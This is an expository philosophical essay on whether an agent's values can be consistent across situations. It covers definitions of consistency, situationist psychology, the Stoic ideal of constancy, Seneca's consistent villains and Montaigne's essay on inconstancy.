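# Whether an agent's values and behaviour can stay consistent across situations

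## What it means to be consistent across situations

An agent is consistent across situations to the extent that the same values guide its conduct at work and at home, with friends and with strangers. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether people can live like that, and whether they should want to. The Stoics, a school that began in Athens around 300 BC, held up the ideal of constancy, which meant wanting and judging by one standard throughout life. Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, thought people too changeable to have a single character. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested schoolchildren's honesty in a range of settings. Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of people's behaviour comes from character and how much from circumstance.

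Some of the disagreement is about the word "consistent". Webber (2006), in *Character, consistency, and classification*, examined a dispute between the philosophers John Doris and Gopal Sreenivasan over whether experiments show that people lack firm characters. Both relied on the phrase "cross-situational consistency" without defining it. Webber argues that they meant different things by it, and that this is partly why Sreenivasan's objections to Doris fail.

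### Four things people call consistency

Suppose an accountant reconciles her clients' books to the cent and once refused a large bribe to overlook a missing invoice. She also cheats when she plays cards with friends for small stakes, and when her brother's creditors call to ask where he is, she lies without hesitation. Is she inconsistent?

An agent can be consistent without acting the same way in every situation. A doctor who gives penicillin to one patient and withholds it from another who is allergic has the same reason for both decisions, and nobody would call her inconsistent. Likewise, the fact that someone tells the truth to clients and lies to creditors is not enough to show that she is inconsistent.

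Perhaps consistency means *following the same principle through different acts*, in which case the answer depends on the principle. "Be honest" fits only her work. "Never let down someone who depends on you" fits how she treats both her clients and her brother, and it leaves her free to cheat her friends at cards, because they don't depend on her. Her profession's code, the *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), requires her to be "straightforward and honest in all professional and business relationships". She can fully meet that standard and still cheat at cards on Thursdays, although a separate rule against conduct that might discredit the profession could apply if the cheating became known. An ingenious observer can find some principle to fit almost any run of behaviour, so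 any verdict on consistency needs a rule for deciding when two situations, or two options, count as the same.

A person can also be consistent by having values that fit together at one time. Philosophers call an agent's values or preferences coherent when acting on them does not require incompatible choices. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, treat coherence as the absence of conflict among a person's mental states, and note that an observer can often spot the conflict without knowing anything about the person's situation. Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it has made a mistake somewhere, whatever her grades or finances. In *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, the test for such cases is whether the attitudes could all succeed together. A person who prefers tea to coffee,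 coffee to water and water to tea fails this test, because whichever drink she picks, she likes another better.

The accountant is harder to call inconsistent. She cares about keeping exact books, winning at cards and her brother's safety, and in an ordinary week no decision involves more than one of them. If her brother became a client and money was missing from his accounts, she might have to choose between exact books and his safety.

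The last candidate is *keeping the same values over time*. If she has been scrupulous at the office, crooked at cards and loyal to her brother for twenty years, she meets this standard very well. Psychologists and philosophers call this stability when it means repeatedly showing the same trait or value in situations of the same kind. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, stresses that stability does not entail consistency across different kinds of situation, and that neither entails that a person's good traits come as a set. He accepts a version of stability and rejects the other two. Consistency across situations does not entail stability either. Someone who is honest everywhere this year and dishonest everywhere the next is consistent across situations within each year but has very little stability.

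### Agents, values, preferences and traits

In the thinnest sense, an *agent* is anything that has aims and chooses what to do in light of them. Many philosophers build much more into the word. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013) describes the mainstream view that an agent has integrated its goals and its judgments of worth into a single consistent pattern and acts from that pattern. On this view, disunity is a defect. Integration here requires more than values that don't conflict, because the values must also govern conduct as one organised set. *Bounded Agency* (Millgram, 2019) criticises recent theory for mostly describing an ideal agent and then understanding real agents by how far they fall short of it. Defining agents as unified partly settles whether an agent can be disunited before any cases are examined, while the thin definition leaves that question open.

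A *value* is something an agent takes to be worth pursuing or respecting, and by which it judges what it and others do. The definition of the word can also prejudge whether values are consistent across situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who designed some of the most widely used surveys of values, defines values as transcending particular situations. Honesty, for example, may be relevant in business, in sports and with family, whereas norms and attitudes are narrower. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists follow a similar definition. By that definition, a concern for honesty that didn't carry over between work and home would hardly be a value, and "values tied to a setting" would be close to a contradiction in terms.

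But the definition allows more variation than it seems to. Schwartz also holds that values are ranked by importance and that people act on trade-offs among several at once. That ranking may change. *Unifying work values* describes values whose content stays the same across the domains of life while their importance varies with a person's role as employee, student or family member. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reports that the psychologists Seligman and Katz went further and proposed that people keep a fairly stable ranking of values in the abstract but re-rank them when a specific issue comes up. The accountant could sincerely put honesty near the top of a questionnaire and still put her brother first when the phone rings.

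According to the philosopher of action Michael Bratman, as Millgram presents him, a person values something when she wants it and has a policy of treating that want as a reason when she deliberates. A policy is a standing intention for cases of a certain kind, and the kind can presumably be as narrow as she likes, so the account sets no minimum range of situations that a value must cover.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. For example, an accountant might rather lose a client than sign a false return. Preferences are more specific than values because they concern particular options, and one preference often reflects several values.

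A *trait* is a disposition to behave in a certain way when the occasion calls for it. According to Doris, a person who has a trait will behave accordingly, in conditions relevant to it, with a probability markedly above chance. He adds that behaviour nearly everyone shows in a situation reveals little about the individual, so the informative situations are those that make the behaviour difficult. The accountant's refusal of the bribe is therefore much better evidence of an honest character than her accuracy in the week of an audit, when most people would be accurate. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether traits like hers are global, showing across widely different situations, or local, such as honesty with clients' money.

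A person can have a trait without valuing it. Doris observes that an honest person presumably values being forthright, while an introvert may wish she were not introverted.

### Values against values, and values against conduct

Suppose the accountant thinks cheating is wrong everywhere, including at cards, but cheats anyway. Her values may be consistent with one another, but her behaviour departs from them. Now suppose she instead thinks anything is allowed at the card table, and would not resent a friend who cheated her. Her behaviour would look the same to her friends, but it would now match her values, and any fault would be in the values themselves.

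Researchers mostly study values through questionnaires, and study conduct by watching what people do. Doris cites a review that often found little or no correlation between people's reports of their own traits and measures of their behaviour. Evidence that people's stated values are consistent therefore does not show that they act on them, and erratic behaviour does not by itself show that their values are inconsistent.

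People can act in line with their values without being good. Doris gives the example of a Nazi who cannot be bribed to spare Jews. His actions match his principles, and both are loathsome. Kiesewetter and Worsnip make the related point that incoherence is a fault in a combination of attitudes, so identifying it does not settle which attitude to give up. An accountant who is honest at work but cheats at cards, and is troubled by the difference, could resolve it either by playing fair or by robbing her clients.

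### Four claims and three kinds of "cannot"

People who are sceptical about consistency may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Most people are inconsistent.
2. Everyone is inconsistent.
3. No agent could be otherwise.
4. Consistency would not be worth having even if it were possible.

Psychological experiments bear most directly on the claim about most people. In one version of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, 65% of participants went on giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level on the dial, and the other 35% stopped before then. The experiment did not follow people from one situation to another, so it doesn't show how any of them behaved elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes this limit. Doris and Gilbert Harman concluded that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices, but Doris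 conceded that the studies left open that a few people might have them. Defenders of virtue can accept that conclusion fairly easily, since Plato and Aristotle already believed that virtue was rare.

Showing that everyone is inconsistent, rather than most people, would take more than a larger sample, because one thoroughly consistent person refutes the universal claim. Even if everyone who ever lived had been inconsistent, it would not follow that they had to be. It is easy to move from saying that people are inconsistent to saying that they cannot be consistent without noticing the difference. *Promises and Consistency* (2017) summarises the situationists, who hold that situations explain most differences in conduct better than global traits do, as inferring that human beings "lack" consistent behaviour, and then glosses this as people, for the most part, not being *able* to act consistently.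 The paper then argues that anyone who accepts the situationists' conclusion cannot make a promise in good faith. This consequence is serious if people are unable to keep to a course when circumstances change, but much less serious if they merely often fail to, since someone who knows that she often fails can take precautions.

Saying that an agent "cannot" be fully consistent can mean at least three things. Full consistency is *logically* impossible if the description of a consistent agent contains a contradiction, in which case no agent of any kind could achieve it. The accountant's loyalties to her clients and to her brother are logically compatible, because he could have gone through life without needing her to cover for him. Full consistency is *physically* impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, for instance through some fact about how human brains work, though that fact might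 not hold for an agent built differently. It is *practically* impossible if only the limits of time, attention and luck prevent it. An agent with 100 commitments would have to check 4,950 pairs for conflicts, and some conflicts only appear among three commitments at once.

Arguments that consistency is impossible can mix these meanings. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Emotional Self-Dissonance*, holds that the whole structure of what a person cares about "cannot be wholly consistent". One of his reasons is that lives keep changing and have many parts, so tensions are bound to arise. This sounds like a practical or physical limit. Another is that it is unclear what it would mean for habits, roles and relationships to line up perfectly. This is closer to a doubt about whether the ideal makes sense, so the two reasons need separate replies.

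An unreachable ideal can still be worth approaching, so the claim that consistency is not worth having needs its own argument. Ratcliffe allows that integration might serve as a guiding ideal, although he finds it implausible that people should aspire to complete consistency. Coates argues in *In Praise of Ambivalence* (2022) that being good at recognising what matters often leaves a person torn, so inner conflict is regularly part of acting well. If Coates is right, the ideal of an undivided will is flawed even for an agent who could attain it. But a person can be torn within a single situation, and she can also live by different values in different places without feeling torn, as the accountant seems to. The value of ambivalence therefore does not by itself show that varying across situations is valuable.

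### Five positions and four questions

The main positions are these:

- The Stoics held that a rational agent can and should act from one coherent set of values in every circumstance.
- Montaigne held that people have no single character for their actions to express.
- Christine Korsgaard and other contemporary philosophers hold that acting at all requires a unified self, so that some unity comes with being an agent.
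- Situationists such as Doris and Harman hold that the traits most people have are tied to particular kinds of situation.
- Others, Millgram among them, hold that a person who is functioning well lives by different values in different settings or stretches of life.

Work on consistency across situations is divided over four questions. When does different behaviour in different situations count as inconsistent? How consistent are people when researchers measure them repeatedly? Does inconsistency make an agent irrational or unhappy? Is full consistency impossible in any sense of the word?

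## The Stoic case for constancy

The Stoic position is the most demanding of the five because it requires one coherent set of values in every circumstance. Reconstructing the Stoics' reasons takes care because no complete work survives by any of the school's first three heads, Zeno, Cleanthes and Chrysippus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* explains that most of the evidence for their views comes from later compilers and from critics, nearly all of them hostile. The fullest surviving discussions of constancy are by Cicero, a Roman statesman and sceptic who admired the Stoics without joining them, and Seneca, a Roman Stoic who advised the emperor Nero.

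Pieced together from these sources, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone wants a happy life, and wants everything else for its sake.
2. People who live in conflict are unhappy.
3. A happy life therefore follows a single plan that never works against itself.
4. Virtue is the only good, so nothing else can give a person a reason to abandon that plan.
5. An adult's mind acts as a whole, with no separate part that could pull her away from what she judges best.
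6. A person who fully understood what is good would therefore want and judge by the same standard in all circumstances.

No ancient author sets it out in this order, and some of the steps are much stronger than others.

### Living in agreement

Zeno defined the goal of life, for which people do everything else, as "living in agreement". Stobaeus, who compiled extracts from earlier writers in late antiquity, explains this as living by "one concordant reason". He says Zeno's argument was that people who live in conflict are unhappy. The Stoics described happiness as "a good flow of life". Rist (1973), in *Zeno and Stoic Consistency*, takes this to mean that a happy person is never taken aback and never has to revise her priorities.

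Rist reads Zeno's argument for consistency as an appeal to observation. Inconsistent people are visibly unhappy, so anyone who wants to be happy has a reason to become consistent. On this reading, Zeno is advising people who want to be happy rather than telling everyone what they ought to do, so he doesn't have to derive a duty from a fact. But people who are happy and inconsistent would be evidence against him, and psychologists have since looked for such people.

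Even if Zeno was right about conflict, it doesn't follow that consistency is enough for happiness, since a person at peace with herself might still be lonely or ill. It also isn't obvious that everyone who lives by different standards lives in conflict, since the accountant has so far kept her aims apart. The Stoics needed a theory of what is good to deal with both problems.

### Why circumstances have nothing to offer

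The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), reports that the Stoics called virtue "a harmonious disposition", worth choosing for its own sake and not out of hope or fear. He adds that virtue tends to make the whole of life harmonious. A disposition that appeared only in court or only on the battlefield would not meet this definition. The Stoics would therefore say that someone who is honest only with clients lacks the virtue of honesty entirely, rather than having a small amount of it.

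The Stoics could be this strict because they thought of virtue as knowledge. Courage, for example, is knowledge of what to fear and what to endure. In their view, a person knows something only if she understands why it is true and how it fits with everything else she knows, so that no argument could dislodge it. They defined ignorance as "changeable and weak assent". Someone who knew what to fear would therefore not lose that knowledge in a frightening place. To have that knowledge, she would also need to know what is worth choosing and what she owes other people, so anyone who had one virtue would have them all.

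The boldest step is the claim that virtue is the only good. One of the arguments that Diogenes Laertius preserves is that whatever is good benefits people and doesn't harm them, just as whatever is hot heats things and doesn't chill them. Wealth and health do not benefit people any more than they harm them, so they are not good. The Stoics called such things "indifferents", and put pain, poverty, disgrace and death in the same class.

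If the Stoics were right that virtue is the only good, circumstances lose most of their power over conduct. A situation usually changes what people do by making it harder to act well or more rewarding to act badly. An accountant who refuses a large bribe might still be tempted by a larger one. Someone who truly thought that money was not a good would not be tempted by any amount, because a bigger bribe would only offer her more of something that couldn't improve her life. By the same reasoning, the Stoics held that a virtuous person under torture is exactly as happy as she was the day before, which Aristotle had thought absurd.

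Although the Stoics held that virtue is the only good, most of them classed health, wealth and reputation as "preferred" indifferents, which a sensible person will normally choose over their opposites. *Vitae philosophorum* distinguishes the value of contributing to harmonious living, which every good has, from the indirect help that wealth or health gives towards a natural life. Ancient critics thought this was confused. If health is worth pursuing because it makes life better, it is a good, and circumstances can again force a choice between it and justice; if it doesn't make life better, there seems to be no reason to pursue it. Diogenes of Babylon, a later head of the school, located the good in "reasoning well" when selecting such things, whether or not one gets them. This keeps virtue as the only good, but it doesn't explain why choosing health over illness is good reasoning.

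Treating virtue as the only good also leaves the practical problem of working out which act is right. If the accountant had to choose between keeping exact books and her brother's safety, a Stoic would tell her that his safety and her own reputation are both indifferents, so she cannot lose anything good by acting justly. She would still have to work out what justice requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no sign that the Stoics had a single principle for settling such cases, although they wrote whole books about them.

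### One mind that changes its judgment

Even a person with perfectly coherent values might fail to act on them. For example, a smoker may think she should stop and still light another cigarette. Plato explained such cases by dividing the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, so that appetite could overcome reason. The early Stoics thought instead that an adult's mind has one ruling part, which is rational throughout, and that all of an adult's actions come from it.

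The Stoics described action as a short sequence. Seeing a slice of cake gives a person the impression that eating it would be appropriate. She can assent to that impression or withhold her assent, and only if she assents does she form an impulse and act. Two people can see the same cake and behave differently because their characters lead them to judge differently.

On this theory, a passion is a mistaken judgment with an impulse attached. Someone who despairs on learning that she has heart disease has judged that something bad has happened to her and that weeping is an appropriate response. The Stoics thought both judgments were false, since illness is an "indifferent", neither good nor bad. A wise person would be free of such passions but would still have feelings, such as joy in her friends' virtue. In *Untir'd Spirits and Formal Constancy*, a study of Stoicism in Shakespeare's Roman plays,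 Miles (1987) points out that Cicero translated the Stoic term for these good feelings as *constantiae*, "constant states".

A smoker can seem to want and not want a cigarette at once. Some Stoics explained this kind of conflict as a person changing her mind back and forth too fast to notice. Chrysippus compared a person in the grip of a passion to a runner, who, unlike a walker, cannot stop the moment he decides to. Some scholars think this comparison suggests that Chrysippus allowed that people can disobey their own reason, but nobody has worked out that reading in detail.

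The standard ancient example of an apparently divided soul was Medea, who in Euripides' play kills her children to punish her husband Jason for leaving her. She declares that she understands the evil she is about to do, and that her anger is stronger than her deliberations. Epictetus, a Stoic of the first and second centuries AD, replied in his *Discourses* that she killed them because she judged revenge to be worth more than their lives. He thought she was wrong, and that she would not have done it if someone had clearly shown her the mistake.

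Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BC, found this kind of answer inadequate. According to the physician Galen, he returned to something like Plato's division of the soul, with irrational powers alongside reason. He argued that a widow may think her husband's death just as bad after ten years as she did on the day it happened, yet her grief has usually faded. If grief were the judgment that the death is bad, it should last as long as that judgment does. Chrysippus had already noticed this difficulty. Posidonius also pointed to animals and small children, who seem to get angry even though the Stoics held that they lack reason. Galen was hostile to Chrysippus, and scholars still dispute whether Posidonius rejected the older theory or only changed its emphasis.

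The dispute matters because the two views differ on how a person could become constant. If Chrysippus was right, she would have to correct her beliefs, and consistent conduct would follow. If Posidonius was right, she could have all the correct beliefs and still need years of training before her feelings matched them. Constancy would still be a sensible aim on Posidonius's view, and he blamed inconsistency and unhappiness on people's following the animal side of their nature. The evidence of grief favours Posidonius. The theory of rapid changes of mind is also hard to test, because a very fast alternation would feel the same as a continuous conflict.

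### One aim, many different acts

A constant Stoic will do different things in different conditions, like the doctor with her penicillin. In the third book of Cicero's *On Ends*, the Roman politician Cato, speaking for the Stoics, compares a good person to an archer. The archer's end is to do everything he can to shoot straight. Hitting the target is something he selects but does not count as his good, so he can still achieve his end if a gust of wind makes him miss. Cato also compares wisdom to dancing, whose end is the performance itself, and contrasts it with medicine and navigation, which aim at a result outside themselves.

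The Stoics looked for consistency in how a person chooses, and expected the resulting acts to vary with the conditions. Similarly, an archer points his bow to one side in a crosswind and straight on a still day, and someone who recorded only the angle of the bow would call him erratic. The comparison doesn't answer the critics' complaint about indifferents, since it is odd to take such care over a target if hitting it is not a good.

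Plans can change too, as long as the person made them with the right condition attached. In *On Benefits*, Seneca writes that a wise man does not alter his decision while everything stays as it was when he made it. He undertakes everything with the reservation that nothing happens to prevent it. Seneca will go to a dinner he has promised to attend even if it is cold, but not if it is snowing. He will get up for a friend's betrothal if he has indigestion, but not if he has a fever. Staying home in the snow is consistent with his decision, because he had decided to go only if the weather allowed.

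Chrysippus applied the same thought to life as a whole. Epictetus quotes him as saying that he would choose what suits his nature while the future was unclear to him, but would want to be ill if he knew he was fated to be. A person who wants things in this way is never at odds with what happens.

Someone could abuse this by breaking every inconvenient promise and claiming afterwards that she had made each one with a reservation. By that standard, nobody would ever be inconstant. A reservation is fair only if the person would have named the condition in advance and would accept it from other people. Snow on a Roman road probably meets that standard, but getting a better invitation does not.

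Cicero's *On Duties*, which he modelled on a lost work by the Stoic Panaetius, gives another reason why consistent people act differently. Everyone, he wrote, has four roles, or *personae*, the Latin word for an actor's mask. Bexley (2022), in *Coherence*, a chapter on identity in Seneca's tragedies, summarises them:

- the role that all human beings share as rational creatures;
- the role that comes from a person's own talents and temperament;
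- the role that circumstances impose, such as being born rich or poor;
- the role that she chooses, such as a career.

Acting well means doing what fits all four. Cicero says that actors choose the plays that suit them best, and that other people should have at least as much sense.

Cicero's most striking example is Cato's death. When Julius Caesar won the civil war in Africa in 46 BC, Cato killed himself, while others on the losing side surrendered. Cicero thought Cato was right, but that the others might have been wrong to do the same in the same situation, because their lives had been gentler and their manners more easygoing. Cato was extraordinarily serious by nature and had strengthened that seriousness by unbroken constancy, so Cicero thought he had to die rather than look at a tyrant's face.

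Cicero is asking here how an act fits with the rest of a life. Surrender was reasonable for an easygoing man but would have been inconsistent with the rest of Cato's life. Cicero also allowed people to change course. He thought someone who has chosen the wrong career should leave it, preferably gradually, and make it clear that she has good reasons. Although he believed temperament could decide whether a man should live or die, he didn't think it could justify vice, because people should follow their own nature only so far as it doesn't conflict with the nature that all human beings share.

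Miles argues that Cicero's ideal differs from Seneca's, although both grew out of Zeno's. Seneca's wise man stands alone, like a rock in the sea, and no disaster can move him. Cicero's good citizen plays his part in society consistently and with restraint. The two ideals could conflict, for example if a man's public role required him to bend and his sense of himself forbade it. Miles also finds the image of the actor ironic, because a performance needs an audience's approval and the Stoics taught people not to depend on what others think.

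### Seneca's single standard

In Letter 20 of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, Seneca asks his friend Lucilius to check whether his clothing matches his house, whether he is generous to himself but mean to his family, and whether he eats frugal dinners but builds luxurious houses. Seneca adds that some people live modestly at home and swagger in public, which shows a mind that hasn't found its balance. He tells Lucilius to adopt one norm and regulate his whole life by it. Seneca's Latin word for this norm is *regula*, which also means a builder's straight-edge. A builder can use one straight-edge on walls of very different sizes, which is close to what the Stoics had in mind.

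Seneca defines wisdom as "always desiring the same things, and always refusing the same things." He tells Lucilius there is no need to add that the things must be right, because nothing except what is right can please anyone for ever. Montaigne later quoted this passage in an essay on how rarely people are this consistent.

If Seneca is right, only a good person can be constant. He says little in Letter 20 to support this, but Letter 19 contains the beginnings of an argument. He writes there that desires form a chain, each beginning where the last one ended. A man who gets the high office he wanted soon stops being satisfied with it and wants a higher one, so he can never settle.

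This is plausible about ambition, but it does not prove what Seneca needs. He defines wisdom as wanting the same things, but his reason for dropping the proviso is about being pleased by the same things. A miser can want money every day for sixty years and never be pleased with what he has. By Seneca's definition he looks wise, at least about money. Seneca could reply that the miser wants a new sum each time, but he would then need a rule for when two wants count as the same, and he gives none.

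Seneca thought few people managed to be constant. He told Lucilius that even those few cannot always keep the same pace, though they can keep to the same path. He was harsher in Letter 120, which Bexley quotes, where he wrote that only the wise man plays the part of one man. Everyone else, he wrote, keeps changing masks, and is sober and serious at one moment, wasteful and vain the next. Seneca urged Lucilius to keep to the end the character he had decided to present, so that people might praise him or at least recognise him, although a consistently bad person would also be recognisable.

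### Consistent villains

Bexley argues that Seneca built his *Medea* around the heroine's effort to be consistent with herself. Euripides' Medea speaks her own name once, but Seneca's speaks it seven times. She measures each plan against her past, decides that greater crimes befit her now that she is a mother, and near the end announces, "now I am Medea". After killing her second son in front of Jason, she climbs into a flying chariot, throws down both boys' bodies and asks, "Do you recognise your wife?" She adds that this is how she usually escapes. She had indeed killed her brother as she fled her homeland, and brought about the death of King Pelias before she left Thessaly.

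Atreus, in Seneca's *Thyestes*, is steadier still. He invites his brother Thyestes home, pretends to make peace, and serves him his own sons for dinner. He calls the crime worthy of Thyestes and of Atreus. Bexley points out that Atreus hardly lies. When Thyestes asks for his children, Atreus assures him that no part of them will be taken from him.

In Seneca's essay *On Providence*, his hero Cato prepares for suicide by repeating his own name, asking what suits his greatness, and ordering his soul to begin the task it has long been planning. Seneca's Medea does all of these things before she kills her children. An observer who looked only for constancy would have to admire them both. Miles likewise finds that constancy in the tragedies can turn into an amoral drive towards self-realisation.

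Cicero had encountered the same difficulty in *On Duties*. To explain what is fitting, he quoted a line an earlier playwright gave to Atreus, "let them hate as long as they fear". Cicero wrote that the line would sound wrong from a just man such as Minos, but that audiences applaud when Atreus speaks it because it suits him. He added that poets may consider what suits the wicked, whereas nature has given human beings a better part to play. Bexley thinks this doesn't resolve the difficulty, since Cicero compares good people to actors and characters as well as to poets. The comparison is careless, but Cicero's ranking of the roles does exclude Atreus, provided that human nature forbids what Atreus does.

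A Stoic can first deny that these villains are constant. Medea calls herself unsteady and says she is carried in all directions. In her last long speech she swings between rage at Jason and pity for her sons, as Chrysippus would expect of someone in a passion. Atreus doesn't waver about his revenge, but it fails to satisfy him at first. After the banquet he complains that even this is too little, and wishes he had poured the boys' blood straight from their wounds into their father's mouth. Both also depend on other people. Medea says that any crime she committed without Jason watching was wasted. Her triumph would have failed if he had been away that day, whereas a Stoic's virtue does not depend on anyone else.

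This evidence concerns two characters in plays by a Stoic, and it doesn't rule out a villain who never wavers. It is inconclusive even about Atreus, because he is praising his own handiwork by the end of the play. Doris's example of a Nazi who can't be bribed is harder to dismiss. He might hate the same people all his life, in every kind of company and without any inner struggle, which would make him constant if constancy only means wanting the same things.

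### Consistent with what?

Rist asks what a life is supposed to be consistent with. He calls the advice to live consistently "purely formal", because it gives a pattern for a life without saying what should go into it. The Cynics, who scorned social convention and with whom Zeno had studied, could have given the same advice, and so could many others. More than one way of life can therefore be consistent, and consistency alone gives no grounds for choosing between them.

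The Stoics held that a good life agrees with nature. Stobaeus credits Cleanthes with expanding Zeno's formula, living "consistently", to "living in agreement with nature", while Diogenes Laertius attributes the longer version to Zeno himself. Rist suggests that Zeno used both. On Rist's account, "consistently" was a sufficient answer for someone who thought, as the Cynics did, that ethics could stand on its own. But people who lived quite differently could accept this formula, so Zeno turned to the study of nature to give it content.

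The Stoics began with the observation that every creature tries from birth to preserve itself. A turtle on its back struggles to turn over without being taught to, even if the effort hurts. Human infants start the same way. As they grow up they acquire reason, which shapes their impulses as a craftsman shapes his material, and they then have a rational nature to preserve. They also grow attached to other people. Later Stoics extended this attachment to the whole human race, arguing that all human beings share in reason and are therefore citizens of one city.

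On this account Atreus is inconsistent after all. He may agree with the self he has become by going wrong, but killing his nephews to torment his brother conflicts with his nature as a rational and social creature. The Stoics thought that nature gives everybody sound starting points, and that people go wrong through the attractions of external things or the influence of bad company. Rist compares this with their image of a bent stick, which a teacher has to straighten.

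Seneca sometimes wrote simply that the happy life is in harmony with its own nature. Bexley cites the classicist Elizabeth Asmis, who notes that "its own nature" can mean either human nature or an individual's. If it means the individual's, Atreus qualifies. The early Stoics disagreed about which nature to follow. Cleanthes told people to follow the nature of the universe alone, and Chrysippus added human nature. Neither mentioned personal temperament, which came in with Cicero's account of roles and ranked below the nature that everyone shares.

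Scholars disagree about how much of this depends on Stoic physics. The Stoics believed that the universe is a living being, that a rational god whom they called Zeus pervades it and arranges everything for the best, and that human reason is part of his. The classicist Julia Annas has argued that Stoic ethics is largely independent of these beliefs, while the philosopher John Cooper thinks the two are inseparable. Zeno's pupils had already disagreed about whether ethical reflection was enough by itself, and Aristo, who thought it was, turned against his teacher.

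Some steps of the Stoic argument depend on Stoic physics more than others. The case for having a single standard needs very little physics, because it rests on what conflict does to people. The claim that virtue is the only good assumes more. Chrysippus defended it by arguing that only the perfection of reason benefits a creature with a nature like ours, which is a strong claim about human beings even if Zeus is left out. On one modern interpretation, the preference for health over illness does depend on Zeus, because a person who cannot see the future chooses health when it is her best guess at what he has planned for her, as it usually is.

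The reply to Atreus depends on the physics most of all. It assumes that people's natural impulses are sound, that reason can fit them together, and that harming someone else puts a person at odds with her own nature. A providential god would guarantee all of this. Rist observes that Zeno never asked whether injuring another person also injures oneself, although his theory required an answer. The later Stoics answered that a person who wrongs a fellow citizen of the universe breaks the law by which Zeus governs it, and that this law is the same reason she has in herself. Without Zeus, a Stoic could still point out that human beings are social animals who tend to live badly when they are cruel to one another, but that would be a generalisation, and Atreus could claim to be an exception.

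## Montaigne's case that people have no single character

Seneca believed that few people manage to be constant, and that philosophy could help the rest. Michel de Montaigne agreed with him about the few but had much less hope for the rest. He was a magistrate in Bordeaux who sold his post in 1570 and worked on one book, the *Essays*, for the last twenty years of his life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel de Montaigne* explains that the title comes from a French verb meaning to try or to test, and that Montaigne thought of himself as testing his own judgment. He argues that people have no single character in "Of the Inconsistency of Our Actions", a piece of about four pages that opens Book II. The argument is easy to miss because the piece looks like a string of anecdotes and quotations.

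### The soldier who got better

Montaigne, in *Essays, Book II* (translated 2018), begins with famous men whose acts don't seem to come from the same person. Nero, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, was asked to sign a criminal's death sentence and wished to God that he had never learned to write. The emperor Augustus changed so abruptly and often throughout his life that even the boldest judges of character gave up trying to sum him up.

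Other stories include a cause for the change. King Antigonus admired one of his soldiers for his courage and told his doctors to treat an illness that had tormented the man for years. Once cured, the soldier fought with much less spirit. When Antigonus asked who had made him a coward, he answered that the king had, by removing the pains that had made his life worthless to him. Another soldier, who served under the Roman general Lucullus, made a fine attack on the enemy after they had robbed him of everything. Once the soldier had made up his losses, Lucullus urged him to take on another dangerous mission, but he told the general to send some wretch who had just been robbed.

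Montaigne concludes that one brave act does not show that a man is brave. Anger, need, company, wine or the sound of a trumpet may have given him courage yesterday, and without them he may be a coward tomorrow. A truly brave man would be brave everywhere, and would bear an illness in bed as bravely as a wound in battle. If a man can face swords but not a surgeon's knife, we should praise the action rather than the man.

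This is a very high standard, close to the Stoics' own. Even Alexander the Great falls short of it, because he panicked at the slightest suspicion that his men were plotting to kill him. Alexander in battle would surely pass Doris's easier test for having a trait. Montaigne half concedes this when he writes that no valour was greater than Alexander's "in its kind", but that it was of only one kind. He also repeats Cicero's remark that many Greeks cannot look at an enemy yet bear illness well, while the Cimbrians and Celtiberians are the other way round. Such people are fairly predictable within one kind of danger, as psychologists who believe in local traits would expect, but their conduct there is a poor guide to how they would face another kind.

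### Judging one act at a time

If conduct depends this much on circumstances, a biographer who describes a man as simply brave or simply cruel has probably invented part of that character. Montaigne complains that even good authors insist on giving each person a single, consistent character. They pick a general characteristic, interpret everything the man did to fit it, and accuse him of pretending when an act won't fit. Nothing the man did could then show the description to be wrong.

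Montaigne recommends relating each act to its immediate circumstances and concluding nothing further from it. He gives two examples of people who concluded too much. When Sophocles' son took him to court, the judges saw one of the old playwright's tragedies and decided that he was fit to manage his household. When the city of Miletus asked the Parians to reform its government, they found the best-kept farms and put their owners in charge. Montaigne thinks both inferences were unsound, because writing tragedies is a different skill from running a house, and a careful farmer may be careless with public business. A card club that made an accountant its treasurer because of her work record would take the same kind of risk.

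According to Prat's *Inconstance et distinguo* (2015), Montaigne's real targets in his essay *Of the inconstancie of our actions* are historians and moralists. Most of the essay's borrowings come from Seneca, but Montaigne neither scolds inconstant people nor urges them to reform. Prat connects his method with the word *distinguo*, "I distinguish", which medieval logicians used when separating the parts of a problem to clarify it. In John Florio's 1603 translation, Montaigne calls it the most universal part of his logic. He applies it to people, dividing one man into moments and traits that don't belong together. Prat points out that the man becomes harder to grasp as Montaigne makes more distinctions.

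This is sensible as a warning against hasty judgment, but it goes too far as a strict rule. If we could infer nothing from what people have done, we would have no reason to trust a friend. A long record can be good evidence even when a single act is not. Montaigne doesn't keep to the rule himself. He grants that it seems reasonable to judge a man by the most ordinary features of his life, and he later advises anyone who wants to judge a man to follow his tracks long and carefully.

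### Seneca's words without Seneca's hope

Montaigne calls a settled course of life the main goal of wisdom, and says it is hard to find a dozen men in all antiquity who kept to one. He then quotes Letter 20, where Seneca defines wisdom and claims that only a just will can stay the same. Near the end, Montaigne writes that people differ from themselves as much as from one another, and immediately quotes Letter 120 on what a great thing it is to play the part of one man. Seneca wrote these sentences to persuade a friend to become constant, but Montaigne uses them to show how far almost everyone falls short.

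Montaigne allows exceptions such as the younger Cato, the Stoics' hero, whom he compares to an instrument so well tuned that anyone who had touched one key had touched them all. His claim is therefore about nearly everyone, which makes it weaker than some later philosophers' claim that nobody could be fully integrated. Melehy's *L'inconstance à l'essai* (2012), a review of an earlier book by Prat, endorses a similar reading, in which Montaigne found inconstancy by observing people rather than deriving it from a principle. Montaigne called inconstancy a vice of human nature but didn't think it was contrary to nature, whereas Seneca treated it as an illness that philosophy could cure.

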